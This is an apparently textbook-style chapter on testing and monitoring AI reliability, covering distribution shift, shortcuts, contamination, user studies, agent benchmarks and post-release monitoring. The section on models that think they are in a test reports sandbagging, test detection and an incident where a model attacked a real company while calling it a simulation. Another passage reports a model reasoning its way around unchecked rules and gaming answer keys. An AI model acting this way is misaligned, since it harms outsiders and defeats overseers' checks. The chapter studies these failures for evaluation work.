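A model's score can fall sharply on new data, even when they come from the same source as the original test data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original teams' steps as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the same photo-sharing site for images uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers on the same platform to check them under the same instructions. They then tested models from a decade of research on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

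Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Network | Original photographs | New photographs | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

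Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 photographs it moves a score by only about one point either way. The results also count against a more plausible explanation, overuse of the old test sets. Researchers had tuned their models against the same photographs for years, so later models might have become good at those photographs and little else. Each extra point on the old set should then have come with less than one point on the new one. Instead, it came with about 1.1 points for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

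The remaining explanation is that the photographs differed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new ones were slightly harder to classify. When they kept only the easiest candidates, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet images.

This result is a problem for anyone who writes a test plan, because both ImageNet test sets fit the same written description of the domain, yet their scores differ by 11 points. If a supplier's plan allows the score to drop by at most five points in fog, the system could exceed that limit on a second set of clear photographs.

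Conditions usually change much more than this in real deployments. Epic, a US maker of hospital software, sold a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared its warnings with their own hospital's patient records. The model distinguished patients with sepsis from others much less well than Epic had reported, and it missed most cases. Google tried an eye-screening model in clinics in Thailand. The model had done well on good photographs of the retina, but nurses often had to take photographs in rooms that were too bright, and the system rejected many of them.

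### Shortcuts that raise the test score

In *shortcut learning*, a network relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but may not in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had used it to mark the skin around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink in a photograph was a good sign of cancer.

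Suppose 80% of the skin cancers in a dataset have ink marks, as do 10% of the harmless lesions. Among 100 cancers and 100 harmless lesions, a program that relies only on ink classifies 80 + 90 = 170 correctly, an accuracy of 85%. In a clinic where the program is used before a doctor examines the patient, no lesion has ink, and the program misses every cancer.

The usual test cannot reveal this, because developers normally set aside some of their data at random for testing, so the test photographs have the same ink marks as the training photographs. A test set ten times as large would only make the 85% figure more precise. The shortcut even raises the score, because the ink reflects information from the doctor's examination that may not be visible on the skin in the photograph. A network that ignored the ink would therefore score lower on the test, even though it would work better in the clinic.

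A tester usually has to suspect such a shortcut to find it. The tester could add ink to photographs of harmless lesions and check whether the diagnosis changes, or collect photographs from a clinic that doesn't use ink. Data from several sites help even when nobody has thought of the ink, because a shortcut that works at one hospital often fails at another.

### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the differences to *underspecification*, which means that many different networks fit the training data equally well and nothing in the training procedure favors the ones that will work elsewhere.

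A pedestrian detector might be trained on photographs in which every pedestrian is on a pavement and every pavement has a pedestrian on it. The network can learn the shape of a person, the look of a pavement or a mixture of the two, and any of these will get a perfect score on such photographs. Only a network that has learned the shape of a person will recognise somebody who steps into the road. What the network learns may depend on the *random seed*, a number that determines its starting weights and the order of the training examples.

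To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They made 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, which had already learned from 300 million other images, varying only the last stage of training. They tested all 80 networks on ordinary photographs and on photographs with strong artificial corruption. The standard deviation in the table measures how much networks of the same kind differed.

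| Photographs | ResNet-50, average accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT, average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |

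If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would typically be half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

Networks with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. On ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, two ResNets gave different answers for 24.5% of the images on average. On images of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 50.9%. The figures fell to 9.4% and 25.3% for BiT, a larger model trained on more data.

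Two medical examples support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random seed. Their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). For two of the networks, confidence matched actual results about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but not equally well on the new one.

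In the other example, on skin conditions, ten networks differed in how well they performed on particular skin types, but only the variation for one type looked systematic (p = 0.03). With four skin types compared, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues rightly call it exploratory.

Because of underspecification, a routine retraining can lower a network's accuracy on images from an unfamiliar camera even when its score on the standard test set stays the same. The tests that a team reruns after an update therefore have to include difficult conditions. Because retrained versions vary, the team can also train ten and keep the one that copes best with blur, which need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. That version's score on blurred images will be slightly too high, because part of its lead is luck, so the team should measure it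 again on new blurred images.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the internet, which can include the questions and answers of public tests. Researchers call this *contamination*. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems of a certain kind, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test's questions. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. If it has memorised the answers to half the questions, it will score 80%. No one can tell from the score alone how many answers the model had memorised.

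Recht and colleagues found that years of tuning image classifiers against the same test photographs caused surprisingly little overfitting. But tuning exposes a model to the test only indirectly, through the choices of researchers who look at its scores. A language model trained on the test answers has a much more direct advantage, so the result for image classifiers doesn't settle whether language models' test scores are reliable.

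The surest protection against leaked test questions is to use ones that did not exist or were not public when the model was trained. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), doctors wrote ten new cases. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, only ten of which are published. It also blocks certain websites during the test, because some of the finished work exists online. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and faulty answer keys have distorted the results of other agent tests.

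A model can also learn what tests tend to check and reward without having seen their questions. In 2026, Anthropic searched the training records of its model Claude Mythos 5 for cases in which the model noted a rule or instruction and then reasoned its way around it. A classifier flagged about 2% of episodes from late in training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. In another 15%, it gave the answer it expected to find in the answer key instead of the one it had worked out. A model that does this can score well on a test whose key is wrong, and its score will then overstate how often it gives users a correct answer.

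### The tested system is not the released one

A chatbot combines a model with other parts, such as hidden instructions, filters, search tools and settings. Testers often access the model through a different interface from the one the public uses. For example, a tester using the interface for software developers might find that a chatbot answers 35% of questions about voting wrongly. The company might object that some of the chatbot's usual safeguards were inactive in that interface.

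The tester could settle the dispute by putting the same questions to the developer interface and the public website and reporting the results separately. With 200 questions on each, a difference between 35% and 20% wrong answers would be too large to be due to chance. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the 35% error rate applies to the product that voters use.

Small changes to a model can also make it less reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company that tests a model, adjusts its tone and releases it without testing it again could therefore miss a large increase in errors.

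Testers sometimes have good reason to use a different configuration from the one customers use. When developers measure how well a model can hack into computers, they usually switch off its filters to find out what it could do if somebody got past them. The results are of little use for estimating how often ordinary customers will run into trouble, which requires testing with the filters on. A test report should therefore identify the exact version, settings and safeguards, and state whether the test measured the model's capability or the frequency of problems in ordinary use.

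### People who don't follow the script

Bean and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public, rather than testers, ask the questions. They gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of the ten medical cases each and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The study randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

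When given the full case directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants chose it in about 43% of cases, with or without a model's help.

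The records of the conversations show where the knowledge got lost:

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full case | Names one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came before the model answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the missing details came up later in only seven of those. More was lost after the model answered, because participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct conditions from those the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the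 model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests did not predict these results. The researchers selected 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, and a model sometimes scored above 80% on the questions for a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching case. Simulated patients, often used as a cheap substitute for people, predicted the results little better. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did, and its results for individual cases had no relationship to theirs. Its results also varied too little. For the course of action, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case were either always right or always wrong in ten attempts, whereas results from people given the same case varied a great deal.

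The study is limited because its participants were not ill, its cases covered common conditions, and its models date from 2024. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, might close much of the gap. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will benefit. The finding about method will probably stay relevant longer than the percentages. If the requirement is that patients make better decisions, the test has to measure patients' decisions and include a control group. Without one, a developer might have reported that 43% of users chose correctly without learning that they would have done as well with a search engine.

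Expert users don't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it, and did worse than the system alone either way.

### From test tasks to work that a client would accept

Tests of AI agents mostly use short tasks that a computer can grade. Paid work usually takes longer, combines several skills and has to satisfy a client. Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to measure the difference. They bought, or got permission to use, 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

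An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The team had first tried detailed checklists, but these showed the evaluation gap on a small scale, because work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

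In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the RLI projects. At about the same time, AI models came close to human experts on another benchmark, which tested separate tasks from many professions, such as writing and web research. The agents' failures on the RLI were often basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, and some submissions had more than one of these problems. In one typical failure, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

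These early scores were too close to rank the agents reliably. The top score of 2.5% was six of 240 projects, and second place was one project behind. GPT-5 scored 1.7% with one scaffold and 0.8% with another, a difference of two projects. The evaluators' reported 94.4% agreement is also less reassuring than it sounds. When nearly every submission fails, two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time. The team did check every submission the evaluators approved, which is a better safeguard against false successes.

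Scores were much higher thirteen months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's November 2026 announcement, reports a score of 41.3% at high effort. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about six points either way. The next-best model in the same table scored 21.3%. The claim that AI agents fail at nearly all freelance projects was true in late 2025 but badly wrong a year later, so any measurement of the gap needs to state the date and the model tested.

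The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and work that evaluators can't judge in a web browser, so even a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that agents can do 41% of remote work. The share of projects an agent completes also differs from the share of their value. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. This is about half its success rate, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

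### Models that think they are in a test

Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which people who test machines normally assume can't happen. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In experiments, models have also deliberately done worse in tests than they could, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

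If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, testing will underestimate how often it fails in use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 3% of real cases, but recognises nine tests in ten and never breaks the rule in those. The measured rate will be 0.3%. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 3%.

Four incidents at Anthropic show the opposite danger, in which models behaved worse because they treated a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July, and Anthropic added the fourth in a longer assessment in September. In each case, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve secret text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.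 The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The usual safeguards against hacking were off.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter the database of a real security company. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

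Anthropic's first account largely accepted the models' explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational errors. The September assessment withdrew that view. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the task history, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When they edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model mostly continued the attack and stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue.

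Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them combined conflicting signs about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. The tests also showed no clear difference between two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks that rewarded it for stopping when it could not finish within the rules. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it, which the company now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

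Anthropic has since recreated the most serious incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The ranking probably reflects a real improvement, because the newer models also did better on most of the original records. The percentages are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly this time, that the situation was simulated. A cautious model might refuse to do the same thing to a real company, or it might wrongly conclude that the company was simulated too. The test software also tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic expects that this raised the rates.

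More realistic simulations would help, but they become harder to build as models get better at spotting artificial details. Testing on real systems avoids that problem but puts outsiders at risk, as the four incidents did. Testers can also record whether the model's reasoning mentions a test, and report results with and without the runs where it does. This only partly solves the problem, because models don't always write down what influences them.

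### Can a test still pick the better system?

Test scores are often more dependable for comparing systems than for predicting how well any one of them will do. In the study by Recht and colleagues, every ImageNet classifier lost 10 points or more of accuracy on new photographs, but the order barely changed. The network that ranked first on the old photographs ranked third on the new ones, where its accuracy equalled that of the best network to one decimal place.

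A stable relationship of this kind can even correct a biased test. For ImageNet, the new accuracy was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A network that scores 80% on the old photographs should therefore score about 69% on the new ones. An organisation that has measured several systems both in the laboratory and in use could draw its own line through the results and use it to forecast how the next system will perform in use, provided that system is similar to the earlier ones.

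The findings of D'Amour and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their networks' ordinary scores barely predicted performance on corrupted images, but the two studies covered different ranges of scores. The models that Recht and colleagues compared scored from 21% to 83% on the original ImageNet photographs, while D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ResNets had nearly identical scores. A test can separate a strong network from a weak one and still be useless for choosing between two that are half a point apart, as buyers of leading products often have to do.

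Rankings also become less dependable when the use is a different kind of task from the test. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 87.2% for the model that came second on the RLI, yet Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many of the RLI's freelance projects as that model. In the medical study, Command R+ was the least likely of the three models to name a relevant condition when tested alone and the most likely to mention one in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversation results overlap.

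Bengio and colleagues conclude that performance in pre-release tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", and that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. They give three reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can guess its way through multiple-choice questions. Good benchmark results also don't guarantee good behaviour in use. In one medical deployment with more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Finally, testers can't foresee every way people will use a general-purpose system. Putting a harmful request into the past tense, for example, has got around some models' safety training.

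The evidence supports that conclusion for open-ended systems and for claims about absolute or rare failure rates. The conclusion would be too broad for a small network with well-defined inputs, such as one for aircraft collision avoidance, where a proof can cover untested cases. Testing before release is also still useful. Bean and colleagues used written cases to expose a serious weakness without putting participants at risk, and a health service could run the same kind of test before offering a chatbot to patients.

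## How is reliability checked after release?

Once a system is in use, its operator can see the inputs it actually receives. These inputs are harder to learn from than a test set because they come without the correct answers. The inputs and the system may also change while the operator is still collecting evidence.

### From the laboratory to full use

ISO's 2021 overview, TR 24029-1, describes three empirical methods that suit checks after release. A *field trial* covers the system's surroundings and how people use it. *A posteriori testing* means judging outputs after the system has produced them, as when radiologists review a sample of last month's AI reports. *Benchmarking* compares several systems on the same task, and an operator can repeat it to see whether the system chosen last year is still a good choice.

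*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls for robustness tests of the AI component while it is running inside the finished application. The developer has to document which of the previously identified disturbances the tests cover and justify the target range for the results. Testing inside the application can reveal, for instance, that a telephone system compresses speech in a way that the speech recogniser has not processed before.

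Engineers often begin with *shadow operation*, in which a new system receives the same live inputs as the old one but nobody acts on its answers. At an emergency call centre testing new transcription software, dispatchers would keep using the old system's transcripts while engineers compared them with the new ones. If the systems disagree on 300 of 10,000 addresses, staff need to listen to only those 300 calls to learn which system is more accurate, because where the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Shadow operation can't show how people react to the new answers, and it works poorly for chatbots, because after the first reply the user is responding to the old system's answers.

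In a *staged release*, the new version acts at first for a small share of users picked at random. Comparing them with everyone else on the same day cancels out events that affect both groups, such as a storm that doubles the number of calls. The small first stage limits the harm but can miss rare faults. Suppose a company gives a chatbot update to 1% of its 50,000 daily users, and the update seriously misleads one user in 2,000. There is a 78% chance that it misleads none of the 500 users on the first day, but after full release it would mislead about 25 people a day. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 6,000 users without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 2,000, which would take 12 days at 500 users a day.

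### How long does a fault stay hidden?

If a network's weights stay fixed during operation, the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires the organisation to regularly collect data that represent actual use and test the network on them against the same thresholds as in verification and validation. Keeping the original thresholds is a good rule because it stops a team from gradually accepting worse results. The organisation chooses how often to test according to the risk. The draft sets no minimum frequency or sample size, although these largely determine how quickly anyone notices a fault.

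Suppose a system that reads invoices makes errors on 2% of them, and staff check 200 randomly chosen invoices a day. A supplier then changes its invoice layout and the error rate doubles to 4%. Staff should now find about eight errors a day instead of four. The standard error of one day's result, at the old rate, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.0099, or about one percentage point.

The rise of two points is therefore only about two standard errors. If staff raise the alarm whenever they find eight or more errors in a day, they will have a false alarm about once every 20 days and still miss the doubled error rate on 45% of days.

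After five days they have 1,000 checks, the standard error is 0.44 points, and the same rise is about 4.5 standard errors. An alarm at 30 errors in five days would catch the doubled rate about 96% of the time, with a false alarm in about 2% of five-day periods. If the system reads 10,000 invoices a day, the fault adds 200 errors a day while staff collect this evidence:

| Checks a day | Days to reach 1,000 checks | Extra errors by then |
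|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 200 |

Staff can look for faults after every check, instead of waiting for the end of a five-day period, by using a *cumulative sum* chart. This old tool of factory quality control keeps a running score. Here the score could rise by 1 for each error and fall by 0.03 for each correct answer, without going below zero. At a 2% error rate, an average day brings 4 errors and 196 correct answers, which lower the score by about 1.9. At a 4% error rate, the score rises by about 2.2 on an average day. An alarm set at a score of 10 would usually go off four or five days after the fault began, and false alarms would be more than two years apart on average.

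These checks work for common errors. If the error rate doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, staff need about 200,000 checks for evidence as strong as the five-day result, which would take almost three years at 200 a day. The sample must also be random. Staff who check only the invoices that customers complain about will learn about some errors but can't calculate the error rate.

### When the right answers arrive late

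NIST's report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing or delayed correct answers among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, whereas staff can check an invoice in a minute.

One response is to monitor the inputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A test for *drift* checks whether recent inputs differ from those used in validation, for example in average loan size or the share of applicants under 25. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing a test according to how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a late one.

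Drift in the inputs is only indirect evidence of a change in reliability. With 100,000 applications in each period, a rise in the share of online applications from 50% to 51% is about 4.5 standard errors, so a statistical test will flag it even if it makes no difference to the model. Missing a real change in reliability is more dangerous. If a large local employer closes, applicants may look the same as before but be much less likely to repay. Researchers call this change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer *concept drift*, and no test on inputs alone can detect it.

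A bank can also use early outcomes to estimate later ones. Suppose 1% of the borrowers in an earlier group had defaulted after three months and 4% after a year. If 1.5% of a new group have defaulted after three months, and defaults keep the same pattern over time, the bank should expect about 6% after a year. With 10,000 loans in each group, the new group has 150 early defaults and the earlier group had 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The forecast would still be too high if the new borrowers were defaulting sooner but not more often.

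If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence is another estimate of its accuracy. An average of 91% on this week's inputs suggests that about 91% of the answers are right. But calibration can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found for some networks on images from a new type of camera. The estimate is therefore least dependable when inputs change, which is when the operator most needs it.

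Sometimes a system's own decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether they were correct. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its records can reveal bad loans but not mistaken rejections. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and track their repayments, but this costs money, and the equivalent experiment in medicine or policing may be unacceptable.

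### Detecting strange inputs and handing over

An operator can also look for individual inputs that the system was not built to handle and pass them to a person. The simplest detectors check the attributes that define the system's domain. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods describes a face-capture system that needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. Software can reject images that are too small.

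Other unusual inputs have no such obvious sign. Engineers can compare the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for its training images, and flag the image if its numbers are far from all of theirs. They can also flag low-confidence answers, though a network may give a high-confidence answer for an input unlike any in its training data.

ISO's draft describes the detector's task rather narrowly, as flagging inputs "completely out" of the system's distribution. The detector for a speech recogniser built for Germany might flag every call in Japanese but none in Austrian German, although the recogniser is more likely to receive Austrian calls and to produce plausible but wrong transcripts of them.

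Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% lie outside its domain. It gets 40% of these out-of-domain inputs wrong, compared with 2% of in-domain inputs, which makes 40 + 198 = 238 errors a day. A detector catches 90% of the out-of-domain inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the in-domain ones, so staff have to review 585 inputs a day. If they get them all right, they prevent about 46 errors, including 36 of the 40 on out-of-domain inputs. The other 192 errors remain, nearly all on in-domain inputs. Whether the reviews are worth the effort depends on how much harm the out-of-domain errors do.

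Handover also takes time. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in five seconds, so a five-second warning has to come at least that far before the hazard. An assessment of handover should therefore include the person's response as well as the detector's score.

Agents need checks before they act, because a later review can't reverse a payment or restore a deleted file. Pan and colleagues recommend passing every tool call and external message through a separate control that the agent cannot disable. Fixed rules can block clearly forbidden actions, while a second monitor looks for sequences of individually harmless steps that together don't fit the task. The response escalates with severity, from extra logging to a pause for human approval to isolating the system. Operators can judge these controls by how many severe actions they miss, how many false alarms they raise, and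 how long detection and containment take.

### What NIST found

NIST's report is based on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring:

| Kind of monitoring | What the operator wants to know | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Nobody has reliable answers to compare with |
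| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and good for users? | Mostly unhappy users fill in feedback forms |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave better when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the rules? | Rules change and differ between countries |
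| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people? | There are few agreed measures of benefit |

Every kind of monitoring faces several obstacles. There are no trusted guidelines on methods, so organisations often don't know what to measure. Some also have no baseline from release to compare with. Monitoring costs money, and companies have little incentive to publish failures. Better records can also conflict with privacy, since the logs that would explain a failure may contain personal data that the company cannot legally share.

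The information needed for these checks is also spread across companies. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and the customers can't see how the model works. An employer may not know which systems its staff use, because some of them ask chatbots work questions through personal accounts.

The report records expert opinion and does not measure how common each problem is. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as companies that deploy or distribute AI. The human problems of monitoring came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues suggest may mean researchers have neglected them.

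NIST leaves open how often to check. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The ISO draft does require a risk-based decision about frequency, and the invoice example shows how a team could make one. The team would first decide how many extra errors it can tolerate, then work out how many checks it needs to notice a fault before errors exceed that number.

### What incident reports can show

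Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems across many organisations and are useful for learning how systems fail. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Other airlines can now test their own chatbots for that mistake, even if it is rare.

Incident counts don't show how often a system fails, because they don't account for how much it is used. If reports about chatbots double in a year while the number of conversations triples, reports per conversation fall by a third. Even that figure depends on what people choose to report. Participants in NIST's workshops noted that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage, and each database has its own criteria for what to include. Small harms spread across thousands of people, such as slightly worse credit terms, may never be reported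 because no single person can see them.

The California self-driving records that Pan and colleagues analysed show what a denominator adds, because they pair each company's exits from autonomous mode with the miles its cars drove:

| Company | Reported events | Events per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
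| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (could be chance) |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with fewer than 100,000 for Zoox. Pony AI had the fewest events but almost three times Waymo's rate.

The rates still don't show which companies are safer, because drivers have fewer reasons to take over on a quiet suburban road than on a busy city street, and some dangerous behaviour involves no takeover. A company could also lower its rate by telling drivers to intervene less. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest recording task-hours or tool calls instead of miles, along with the version of the system. They found no public repository that records this information for agents in the field, so current incident reports can't support claims about how often agents fail.

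### When the system changes

Teams that monitor a system usually assume it is still the one they tested. Installing a network on different hardware can make this false even without retraining. To save memory, engineers often store each weight in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. If the weights run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can shift a weight by up to 0.004, which is enough to change some close decisions. The draft of ISO 24029-3 recommends statistical tests to confirm that such changes do not push the network past its thresholds. Back-to-back tests of the old and new versions can show which decisions have changed.

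The draft requires a network that keeps learning in use to be tested on both the updated data and the earlier data. A speech recogniser that learns from winter calls might get better at understanding callers who cough but worse at handling traffic noise through open windows in summer. A test on recent calls would show only the improvement. Where a periodic re-evaluation is planned, ISO also requires it to repeat the original verification and validation and to document how both the network and its domain have changed.

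Pan and colleagues would extend retesting to any change in a prompt, policy, tool or workflow, but would retest only the parts that the change affects. This is difficult for customers who rent a model over the internet, because the supplier may replace the model without notice. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases.

A customer can detect some of these updates by running a fixed set of private cases every night. Suppose a model normally gets about 470 of 500 cases right and one night gets 440. The drop of six percentage points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Since the cases are the same, the cause is probably the model, its settings or the software around it. If the nightly score stays level while errors on live work increase, a change in the live inputs is more likely.

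The nightly cases cover only what the customer thought to include, so an update can make the model worse at other tasks without being detected. It is safer to use a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and to test each replacement before switching. A customer who runs an open-weight model on its own machines has full control over when to update, but has to do its own maintenance.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

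Reviewing a medical device every time its neural network is retrained may leave patients with an outdated network, but skipping review may expose them to an untested one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this through *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer submits a plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

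The guidance divides a plan into three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and states whether they will apply to every device or only to some, for example at one hospital.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the network, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the criteria that the new version must meet.
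3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, the plan for a hypothetical network that finds fractures in X-rays of adults might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 92% of fractures on each new scanner, and its detection rate on the old ones to fall by no more than one percentage point, using test images not used in training. If an update meets both criteria, the manufacturer can release it and tell users what has changed; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The manufacturer couldn't use this plan to start diagnosing children, because that would change the device's intended use.

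If the manufacturer's criteria allow each update to be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates can lower the share of fractures found by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing each update with the originally authorised version prevents this. ISO's draft keeps the thresholds from before release for the same reason.

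## How do test results become an argument that a system is fit for use?

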